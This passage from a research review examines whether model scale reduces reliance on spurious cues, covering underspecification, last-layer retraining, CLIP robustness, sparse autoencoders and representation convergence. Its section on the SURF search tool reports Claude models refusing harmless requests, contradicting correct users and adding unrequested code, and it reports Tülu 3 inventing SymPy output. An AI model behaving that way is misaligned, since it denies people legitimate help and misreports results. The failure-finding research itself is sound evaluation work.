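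Experiments with real networks fit this analysis. Bell and colleagues altered the Waterbirds dataset while keeping the same type of network, and measured how much of the task's difficulty came from the false cue, the background. The amount rose when they made the background a better predictor or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the background. But they argue that the model matters too, because a network that processes only greyscale images cannot rely on colour, however well colour predicts the label.

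D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term "structural failure" for cases where the best predictor on the training data has to use a spurious cue. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The doctors may have known things that the image doesn't show, so the ink carries information and an ideal learner would use it. But such a network would be of little use to a doctor who hadn't yet judged the lesion.

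More data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* studies DPO and RLHF, two methods of training language models on people's preferences between answers. It offers a proof that, under certain assumptions, both methods give spurious features some weight even with infinite data, and a high weight when those features are strongly correlated with what people value.

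### Rules that the data cannot tell apart

Structural failures are only part of the problem. D'Amour and colleagues point out that in many perception tasks the core features are enough to identify the label with high certainty. A network can still learn the wrong rule if a spurious cue fits the data equally well, as location did with the stars and moons. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind. The data then don't indicate which of those models the designers wanted.

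D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training the same model repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets its starting parameters. The copies did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on tests designed to expose particular weaknesses. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language tasks and predictions from health records. If the data had forced every copy to use the same false cue, the copies should have shared the same defect.

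When several rules fit the training data, extra capacity doesn't remove the ambiguity. A larger network can usually represent every rule that a smaller one can, along with others, so more rules tend to fit the data. The network's tendencies, such as simplicity bias, then determine which one it learns. Size could still matter if those tendencies changed as networks grew.

*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested this on language models. In one experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. Either the language or the presence of code was enough to tell them apart. When given Spanish prose and English code, the model classified them by language.

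The project repeated this with many pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a strength, like a chess rating. The strengths correctly predicted the winner in 92.4% of pairs left out of the calculation. The feature ranking in a 32-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.82 with the original ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from other developers had correlations of 0.87 and 0.86. A nineteenfold increase in size therefore changed the preferences only slightly more than switching to another developer's model did.

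Size did have some effect. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) were among the weakest features in the small model. They were stronger in a 27-billion-parameter model, and harmful advice gained the most. The larger model also responded well when the prompt named the intended feature, even for difficult features such as lying, so it could use an instruction to resolve ambiguity in the examples.

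These results are provisional. An AI system carried out most of the experiments, and the write-up says that at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong.

### Searching for accidental lessons

Language models pick up many such cues in post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, describe how developers assemble the data for this stage from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. A dataset of coding problems may happen to use unusually formal language, and the model may then learn to produce code whenever a user writes formally, even when the user doesn't want code.

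Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to search for these failures. It works as follows:

1. The researcher describes a type of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. SURF picks up to five attributes from a long list, such as "the query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them.
3. The model under test answers the prompt, and another language model grades the answer from 0 to 100, where anything above 70 is a clear failure.
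4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it.
5. The next round favours attributes with high weights, so the search concentrates on combinations that cause failures.

A typical round has 360 prompts, and a typical search runs for up to 20 rounds, with 15 searches in parallel. Murray and colleagues then reported what share of the 75 final outputs were failures. These are their figures for three models from Anthropic, listed from the smallest tier to the largest:

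| Behaviour in the wrong place | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Contradicting a user who is right | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Writing code nobody needs | 28% | 15% | 32% |
| Analysing a problem and ignoring the user's distress | 12% | 91% | 39% |
| Using mathematics where it isn't relevant | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages measure how often a determined search succeeded, not how often users would see these failures. At the typical settings, the 15 searches could try up to 108,000 prompts between them, so a model that refused only one harmless request in a thousand could score 100%. But when Murray and colleagues reworded the best prompts and ran them again, most types of failure recurred in tens of percent of the answers. Adding the standing instructions Anthropic publishes for its models made the failures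 much rarer.

Opus did far better than the smaller models on refusals and contradictions, but it did worst on needless code, and Haiku was the least likely to ignore distress. Even Opus's better results can't be credited to size, because Anthropic has not published the three models' parameter counts or training data, and the models may differ in both. Opus 4.5 also helped to grade the answers, including its own, which could have raised its scores.

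Some of these failures occur even when the model knows the answer. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku replied that this was incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. In a similar test, it answered "no" all 20 times to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Haiku clearly represents the sum but contradicts people when it shouldn't, and more capacity for arithmetic would not obviously fix that.

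### Tracing failures to the training data

Murray and colleagues could not search Claude's private training data for the causes, so they turned to Tülu 3, a model that the research institute Ai2 made by post-training Llama 3.1. Ai2 published all the data it used. A second tool, TURF, traces a bad answer back to the training examples that may have caused it.

TURF first uses a language model to list ten attributes of every prompt and ten of every response in the training data, then sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. Given a bad answer, one language model describes it without being told what is wrong with it, and another picks the attributes most responsible for the failure. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts how often each group of prompt attributes accompanies them. The likely trigger is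 the attribute of the user's prompt whose group has the highest count.

Tülu 3 answered a formally worded question with unrequested code, and TURF identified the formal vocabulary as the trigger, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The model also sometimes names Ai2 as the maker of other companies' language models. Only 220 of its 940,000 training prompts concern its own identity, but they were enough for it to learn an overly broad rule.

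Some of these cues reduce accuracy. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. Most of that dataset's responses use the Python library SymPy, which Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often. It made up the library's output, which was often wrong, and its accuracy fell.

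Murray and colleagues also changed the training data and retrained, to test whether patterns in the data caused the failures they matched. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also rejected true premises, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of the false-premise examples or adding questions with true premises made it less likely to do so. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. This is overgeneralisation caused by underspecified data, since "always reject the premise" fitted all of the false-premise examples.

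### One dataset, three sizes

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three had the same supervised fine-tuning data (example prompts with model answers), and the rest of their post-training was similar. This makes them a much cleaner test of the effect of size than the Claude models.

Murray and colleagues tested three learned habits. The models gave very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, wrote code without an introduction when a prompt contained "Write a Python function", and used a particular format for mathematical solutions when the question included a character's backstory. Murray and colleagues measured how much more often each habit appeared when they added its trigger to a set of prompts.

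All three model sizes had clearly learned these correlations, though the 8-billion-parameter model overfit to them most consistently. Murray and colleagues saw no obvious pattern as size increased and concluded that scale doesn't massively affect how strongly models learn such features.

Three habits are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from size. The smallest model was the main test bed, and if the researchers chose the habits because they were prominent in it, that choice would also tend to make it look worst. A larger model that fit the data better would not necessarily drop the habits. Short answers in Malay matched the training data, so a model that predicted that data perfectly would give them too.

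In the 8-billion-parameter model, the habits also generally survived later stages of training. Training on preferences and then on problems with checkable answers strengthened some habits and weakened others.

### What made CLIP robust

Training data also turned out to be the explanation in an earlier dispute about image models. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, typically lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP lost only 6. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so it was unclear which difference was responsible.

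Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, compared five possible causes. They were the amount of data, its distribution (what kinds of images it contains), learning from captions, using text prompts at test time, and the training objective. More accurate models usually do better on unfamiliar images too, so Fang and colleagues measured effective robustness, which removes this advantage:

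$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\right)$$

The function β gives the accuracy expected on the new images from an ImageNet-trained model with a given ImageNet accuracy. If CLIP and a typical ImageNet-trained model both scored 75% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 69% on the new images and the other model scored 63%, CLIP's effective robustness would be 6 points.

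To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some networks on these photographs with the text as captions and others with ordinary labels. The two kinds were about equally robust, and neither came close to CLIP. They then trained a network on a more varied set of 15 million Flickr images, first using the images alone and then using simple labels taken from some of the captions. Its effective robustness was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions. The variety of the images therefore seemed to account for most of CLIP's advantage.

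Fang and colleagues didn't vary model size themselves, but relied on a finding by CLIP's developers that it had no effect on robustness. Their measure, effective robustness, also misses one way that size could help, because it stays the same when a larger model improves on familiar and unfamiliar images together.

Later research confirmed that the data matters but ruled out near-copies of the test images on the web as the main reason CLIP did well. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M, a public dataset of web images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in a test set of sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. They retrained CLIP after removing every web image that was closer to a test image than any ImageNet training image was. Accuracy fell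 on some tests but stayed high overall, so other properties of the data must matter. Training on a selection of 100 million images, a quarter of the dataset, was enough to match the original accuracy.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same group, reports a similar pattern in language models. It plots loss on general text against loss on test questions for more than 6,000 saved models. Models trained on the same data fell on the same curve whatever their size, but changing the data moved them onto a different curve. For example, two 417-million-parameter models with the same design both had an average loss of 3.58 on general text, but their average loss on the test questions was 4.04 or 4.78, depending on the training data.

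The models were small by current standards, although the researchers think larger ones are unlikely to behave differently. The test questions covered common sense and school subjects, and the losses were averages, so a larger model could have learned some rare exceptions without its loss visibly departing from the curve.

### The reply from those who credit capacity

Someone who thinks capacity matters can accept all of this and still argue that few datasets pair the core feature with the cue in every example. The web contains some photographs of cows on beaches, though not many. On this view, training data usually include a few examples that would correct a shortcut, but only a large model learns from them.

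Suppose an animal's shape always identifies it and the background does so 99.9% of the time. An ideal learner would ignore the background. A small network might rely on the background and use its limited capacity for something else, as Huang and colleagues' narrow networks did when they neglected rare tasks. A larger network would have room to learn the shape as well.

The Redwood project offers some support for this. When it added counterexamples to the training data, what the model learned depended on their number, not their share of the data. If one document in 10,000 separates two rules, a million documents contain 100 useful examples and a billion contain 100,000, so rare examples could be enough in a very large dataset. This helps larger models partly because developers train them on more data, but a large network may still memorise the exceptions without changing its rule.

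The reply is less convincing for post-training, where the datasets are much smaller and a developer may have written every example of a behaviour to the same pattern. The pretraining data for Llama 3.1, which Ai2 post-trained to make Tülu 3, very probably included the fact that Franklin invented the lightning rod. Tülu 3 still denied it, because none of the 250 examples of rejected premises showed when to accept one. In this case, adding the missing examples is a more direct remedy than adding parameters.

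Even with many separating examples, a model doesn't always learn the intended feature. The Redwood project also trained its 1.7-billion-parameter model on three of the four combinations of two features, such as Spanish code, English prose and English code, with labels that followed the weaker feature. The model classified the missing combination correctly for only 69% of the feature pairs. It failed mostly when the competing feature was much stronger than the labelled one. Repeating this experiment with larger models would show whether capacity helps a model learn from separating examples.

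## Whether larger models represent concepts more separately

The argument that small models merge concepts is a claim about their internal representations, so researchers can test it by examining those representations as well as by looking for mistakes. But saying that a network represents cows separately from grass could mean any of three things:

- Cows are readable if a simple classifier could work out from the network's internal activity whether a cow is present, whatever the background.
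- Cows are separate if they have a direction of their own in that activity, which hardly overlaps with the direction for grass.
- Cows are used if the network's answer depends on them.

A network can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose its activity has two dimensions, with cows along (1, 0) and grass along (0.8, 0.6), so that the two directions overlap by 0.8. A picture with an amount c of cow and g of grass produces the activity

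$$h = c\,(1,\ 0) + g\,(0.8,\ 0.6)$$

An output layer that measures activity along the cow direction gets c + 0.8g, so a field with no cow (c = 0, g = 1) scores 0.8, close to the 1 that a cow without grass would score. The weights (1, −4/3) give exactly c, because the contribution from grass is 0.8 − 4/3 × 0.6 = 0. An output layer can therefore recover c exactly even though the cow and grass directions aren't separate. An output layer with the weights (0, 1) gets 0.6g, which depends only on the grass.

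Overlap still makes the cow reading noisier, because weights that cancel out the grass have to be larger and so amplify any noise in the activity. With an overlap of ρ, the variance of the noise in the reading grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 2.8 at an overlap of 0.8 and 50 at 0.99. At an overlap of 1, the concepts have merged and no weights can distinguish them.

### Retraining only the last layer

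In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether the core feature can still be read from networks that rely on a false cue. They trained each network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer. They trained the new layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group, keeping the rest of the network frozen. The new layer can only change how much weight each existing feature gets, so it could not have separated birds from their backgrounds if the rest of the network had merged them.

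The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after, along with the results of group DRO. That method trains the whole network, giving more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, and requires a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
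| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining one layer did about as well as training the whole network for robustness. It lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points, as expected when a network stops using a cue that is usually right.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was only 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when the same birds were placed on a plain grey background. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the first network had learned to recognise birds almost as well despite the false cue.

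Pre-training on ImageNet may explain part of this result, since ImageNet includes many pictures of birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in small networks trained from scratch on paired images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit above a more complex image. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training examples, the class of the complex image could be read from the network almost as well as from one trained without the digits. It was much harder to read only when the digit always matched the label and the complex image was a car or a truck.

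### What improves the features

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses the same procedure for measurement. Worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer shows how easily the core feature can be decoded from the network's representations, regardless of how the original network used that feature.

By this measure, training for robustness hardly improved the features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO, a robust training method. After the researchers retrained the last layer of both networks, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. With the last layer retrained, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points across six image and text datasets. The methods had mostly improved how the networks weighted features that ordinary training also produces.

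Similarly, when networks were trained for a long time with reweighting, worst-group accuracy fell late in training on several datasets, but retraining the last layer recovered most of the loss. Even if large networks memorise exceptions and keep the shortcut, they may still represent the core feature well but give it too little weight.

The choice of network and its pre-training affected the features much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and another 78 on CelebA. Networks with higher average accuracy generally had more readable core features. After retraining, a large ConvNeXt reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9% for the much smaller ResNet-50.

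The larger network's advantage may come from its pre-training rather than its capacity, because it had also pre-trained on a larger collection of images, in which many of the bird types in Waterbirds are categories. A ConvNeXt pre-trained on that collection scored 94% when Izmailov and colleagues trained only a last layer for it, and 94.3% when they also trained the rest of the network on Waterbirds. A pre-trained ResNet-50 scored 88.2% without training its features on Waterbirds, but a ResNet-50 that started from random parameters and trained only on Waterbirds was not competitive. The two ResNets are the same size, so the difference between them comes from pre-training.

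### How far this counts against the capacity argument

These results are strong evidence that ordinary image networks have enough capacity to represent the bird, even when they rely on the background. They represent both but give the background too much weight, and a larger network could do the same.

The merging argument may still be right about models with less spare capacity. A ResNet-50 has more than enough capacity for Waterbirds, which has two classes and fewer than 5,000 training images. A language model has to represent far more, and Huang and colleagues' small OLMo models represented the features needed for rare tasks less fully. Retraining the last layer can't recover a distinction that the earlier layers have lost.

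Some networks also fail to learn the core feature even when they have the capacity to. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer image network that quickly learns the false cue, while its representation of the core feature barely changes from its random starting point.

Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with texture also show a limit. Image classifiers often go by texture when it conflicts with shape, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Retraining the last layer on images with their natural textures removed raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%, so the features themselves made a large difference here.

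There is also some doubt about why retraining works. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* found that retraining the last layer can greatly improve worst-group accuracy, with group labels needed only to choose between models. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* examines why this helps even when the held-out examples are an unbalanced subset of the training data. Its experiments did not support its first proposed explanation. The improvement may therefore not come entirely from breaking the link between cue and label, although the frozen features must have contained enough information for the improvement to occur.

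### Why counting features is misleading

A readable concept may still overlap with others. To look for separate directions, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe the activity of the first. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, z is a much longer list of feature strengths, and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for having many active features, such as λΣ|zᵢ|. Each active feature then often corresponds to something a person can name, such as "birds" or "legal language".

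Researchers can interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, or by changing its strength and seeing how the model's output changes. Only the second method shows that the model uses the feature.

Training an autoencoder on a small model and another on a large one, then counting the features, does not by itself show which model represents concepts more separately. The count depends partly on the dictionary size (the length of the feature vector z), which the researcher chooses. A larger dictionary tends to divide broad features into narrower ones, and this effect, called feature splitting, can happen without any change in the model.

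For example, suppose a model represents a black cat by adding a direction for "black" to a direction for "cat", both of length 1 and at right angles. An autoencoder with those two features needs a strength of 1 on each, so the penalty is 2λ. If its dictionary has room for a third feature that points halfway between them, a strength of √2 on that feature alone produces the same activity, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The autoencoder gains a "black cat" feature although the model represents colour and animal as before.

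*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger autoencoders may learn concepts that smaller ones missed, but may also combine concepts into narrower ones to improve sparsity. A new feature for penguins in a larger autoencoder might therefore reflect a distinction the model already made, or just a way to describe the model's activations with fewer active features.

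Dictionary sizes also vary for practical reasons. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), the autoencoder for a 70-million-parameter model had 32,768 features, while the one for a 130-million-parameter model of a different design had 12,288. The sizes differed because the researchers used an existing autoencoder for the smaller model but had to train their own for the larger one. Another problem, raised in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is that autoencoders that function alike need not find the same features.

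A fair comparison between model sizes would use the same text and similar reconstruction accuracy, with several dictionary sizes and several training runs for each. It would then check whether particular pairs of concepts, such as canaries and penguins, share fewer features in the larger model. Such comparisons seem to be rare. The better evidence for separation comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that token directions overlap less in wider language models, though this mostly concerns chance overlap rather than overlap between related concepts.

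### When sharing is correct

Larger models may also share some representations more. Anthropic reported in 2025 that more features responded to the same idea in several languages in a larger model than in a smaller one. If sharing were only a way to save space, we would expect the smaller model to share more, because it has less space.

Sharing is correct here because almost everything true of a dog is also true of a "chien", the French word for dog. A model with unrelated representations for the two words would have to learn separately in each language that dogs bark. A small model might do this if it relied on patterns within each language and never learned how the two languages correspond. A larger model would then share more because it had learned that correspondence.

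We can't tell from the amount of overlap between two representations whether a model has abstracted a shared concept or merged distinct ones. Suppose a model represents "dog" as d + e and "chien" as d + f, where d stands for the animal, e for English and f for French. If all three directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the cosine similarity of the two words is 0.5. "Canary" and "penguin" would have the same similarity if each combined a shared bird direction with a direction of its own, with the same lengths and angles.

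A better test is whether the difference between the words can still be read from their representations. In this example the representations differ by e − f, so the model can still tell the languages apart. If it had merged the words completely, it could not use the word to decide which language to answer in.

Researchers could also check which facts carry over between languages. If a model learns in English that a certain breed of dog is prone to deafness, that should carry over to French, but the fact that "dog" rhymes with "log" should not carry over to "chien". The French word "pain" means bread, so a model that shares representations by meaning would place it near "bread" in a French sentence, while a model that merged words by spelling would connect it with suffering.

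Changing the model's activity directly would show whether it uses the shared part. If it does, replacing the direction for dogs with the one for cats should change the animal in both its English and its French answers without changing the language. A larger model could pass all these tests by sharing more of the meaning across languages while keeping the languages distinct.

### Whether larger models converge

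*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that capable models are approaching the same representation of the world. Part of the explanation is the capacity hypothesis. If there is a best representation for what models have to learn, a larger model is more likely to be able to approximate it. Two large models should therefore have more similar representations than two small ones.

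Capacity alone would not guarantee this, because a larger model can also express more needlessly complicated solutions. Huh and colleagues therefore also point to networks' bias toward simple solutions, and to training on many tasks, which rules out representations that suit only a few of them.

To compare two models, researchers listed the inputs that each model represented most similarly to a given input, then calculated the proportion of these nearest neighbours that the two lists shared. Among 78 image models, those that performed well on more tasks agreed more with one another. In a comparison using captions and their matching pictures, language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with image models.

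However, agreement between language and image models reached only 0.16 out of 1. For lists of ten neighbours, that would mean sharing 1.6 neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

Even perfect convergence would not mean that spurious correlations had disappeared from the representation. Huh and colleagues analyse an idealised model that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Its best representation satisfies

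$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

The left side measures how similar the representations of a and b are. The fraction on the right is how often a and b occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. Its logarithm is 1.5 if cows and grass occur together 4.5 times as often as chance predicts, and −1.6 if cows and beaches occur together a fifth as often as chance predicts. The best representation therefore places cows closer to grass than to beaches, and a larger model would only reproduce this more accurately.

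The model need not confuse cows with grass, since it would also represent cows as close to milk and grass as close to lawnmowers. But an output layer could still rely on the link between cows and grass. Huh and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about social bias. If they are right, larger models should exaggerate the biases in their data less, but will still reflect them.

Several papers from 2026 question the evidence for convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) limits the claim to local neighbourhoods. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain that larger models still share more neighbours after the similarity scores are calibrated, but that calibration largely removes the growth in a measure comparing the overall arrangement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites this work in arguing that the apparent agreement may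 partly be chance, and that agreement between models doesn't establish that they represent the same reality. For example, two models trained on the same cow photographs could agree because they had learned the same shortcut.

Models also share fewer nearest neighbours when researchers test them on more inputs. Among a thousand photographs, the ten nearest to a canary might be assorted small birds, whereas among a million they might all be canaries in similar poses. Models could produce the same list from the smaller collection but different lists from the larger one. Some researchers have concluded from this decline that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of it to the method, because a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance as the collection grows.

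*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means the models arrange their representations identically, untrained models had a similarity of 0.864 and trained models 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore came from the models' shared design, and training made them less alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the inputs used in a comparison also affect the result, so capacity alone is unlikely to explain the result.

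### Single units in larger image models

If larger models have enough room to give each concept its own unit, those units should be easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with nine image networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network used to illustrate clearer concepts in Olah's theory.

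They recruited at least 63 people for each network and tested about 84 of its units, chosen at random. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Someone who understood what the unit responded to should do well, and guessing would be right half the time.

Participants were right about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs, with little difference between networks. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Pre-training on 400 million images instead of about 1 million did not help overall either. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with images that produced less extreme activity, accuracy fell sharply. So people's understanding of the units was limited even when they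 did well on the easier test.

This is good evidence that making a network larger doesn't automatically produce one clear unit per concept. It is weaker evidence about whether larger networks represent concepts more separately, because the test relies on features corresponding to single units, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. The largest network tested was also small by current standards.

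### Identical outputs, different representations

A network can wrongly split one concept as well as wrongly merge separate ones. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call a representation fractured if it handles the same idea with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if ideas that should be independent affect one another. They suggest that ordinary training tends to produce both problems and that larger scale may not fix them.

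Kumar and colleagues' main example is a network that draws a skull. It receives the coordinates of each pixel and outputs its colour, so researchers can display the activity of every internal unit as an image. The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where people picked images they liked and an algorithm bred new networks from them. Kumar and colleagues copied the network's architecture, gave the copy random weights and trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull.

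The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their internal images differ. The Picbreeder network represents the skull's left–right symmetry in its early layers and builds both sides from the same information. The other network shows no such symmetry until its final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network might open the mouth or make one eye wink, while changing one in the other network distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights in random directions, in case changing one weight at a time had hidden similar structure in the second network, and the difference remained.

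The architectures are the same, so capacity can't explain the difference. The second network could have represented the orderly solution, but it learned a disorderly one that was just as accurate. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still respond differently to an intervention.

It is less clear whether this matters for large models. The skull network trained on a single picture, and nothing in the task rewarded it for representing symmetry once instead of twice. A model trained on many faces would save a great deal of capacity by representing symmetry once. The experiment also didn't compare networks of different sizes.

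Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence from language models. In each of three trials, GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. They take this as a sign that it added different kinds of object by different methods. However, it could have used a single method that the words for animals disrupted. The experiment did not examine the model's internal activity. Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors become subtler or disappear in larger models, but argue that the fractured representations could remain.

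### Categories in people and language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared the categories in language models with those of people. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from psychology experiments in the 1970s. Participants in those experiments had rated how typical each item was of its category, and they rated a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin.

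The researchers took more than 40 models, with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, and grouped the items by how similarly each model represented them. They scored how well the groups matched the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times its size.

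The models reflected typicality, or how good an example of a category people consider something to be, much less well. Shani and colleagues measured how close words such as "robin" were to category names such as "bird" in each model's input layer, and compared this with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models trained to predict the next word, including large ones. BERT learns by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, which may produce more useful representations of single words.

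These results suggest that a model's type affects how closely its categories resemble human ones more than its size does. But a low correlation shows only that the difference between a robin and a penguin doesn't appear as distance from the word "bird". The model may still encode the difference in a form that a trained classifier could detect.

Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress their categories more than people do. They score a set of groups C by

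$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify an item's group, such as 1 bit for two equal groups or 3.3 bits for ten. The second is how far the items' representations eᵢ are from their group's average, weighted by β. A lower score means a more efficient trade-off between having few groups and keeping the items in each group similar. The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories, which Shani and colleagues interpret as a sign that people give up efficiency for richer meaning.

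However, the comparison favours the models. Their groups came from k-means, which tries to make the second term as small as possible using the model's own representations. People formed their categories without seeing those representations, so their categories would probably score worse even if they were just as compact in people's minds.

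## Image models: whether scale reduces reliance on backgrounds and other false cues

Image models are well suited to testing how size affects reliance on false cues, because researchers can often change the cue without changing the object. Some tests compare a model's accuracy on the same animal in common and uncommon settings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. Others use images that contain the false cue but not the object, or give an object a misleading texture.

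Most recent studies test CLIP models, which can classify an image by picking the class name that matches it best. Developers have released CLIP models of several sizes trained on the same images, so researchers can compare sizes without changing the data. The main studies date from 2024 and 2025, so they don't cover the leading systems of 2026.

### How much a gap should shrink anyway

The gap between groups can shrink as models improve, even if they rely on the cue as much as before. Judging the effect of size therefore requires estimating how much the gap would shrink from the rise in accuracy alone.

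*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, cites a finding that accuracy on unfamiliar images follows a straight line when plotted on a log-odds scale. In the simplest version of this pattern, an uncommon background divides the odds of a right answer by the same factor k for every model:

$$k = \frac{p_c/(1-p_c)}{p_u/(1-p_u)}$$

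Here p_c is accuracy on common backgrounds and p_u is accuracy on uncommon ones. A model that is right 80% of the time on common backgrounds has odds of 4. If k is 2, its odds on uncommon backgrounds are 2, or 67%. A model with 90% accuracy on common backgrounds and the same k would score 82% on uncommon ones. The gap shrinks from 13 points to 8, although uncommon backgrounds still halve the odds of a correct answer. A falling k is therefore better evidence than a shrinking gap that a model relies less on backgrounds.

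This is only a rule of thumb because the real line may have a different slope. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), simple methods with low accuracy fell near the line fitted to ordinary neural networks on four sets of unfamiliar images, but the fit was less reliable on three others.

### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

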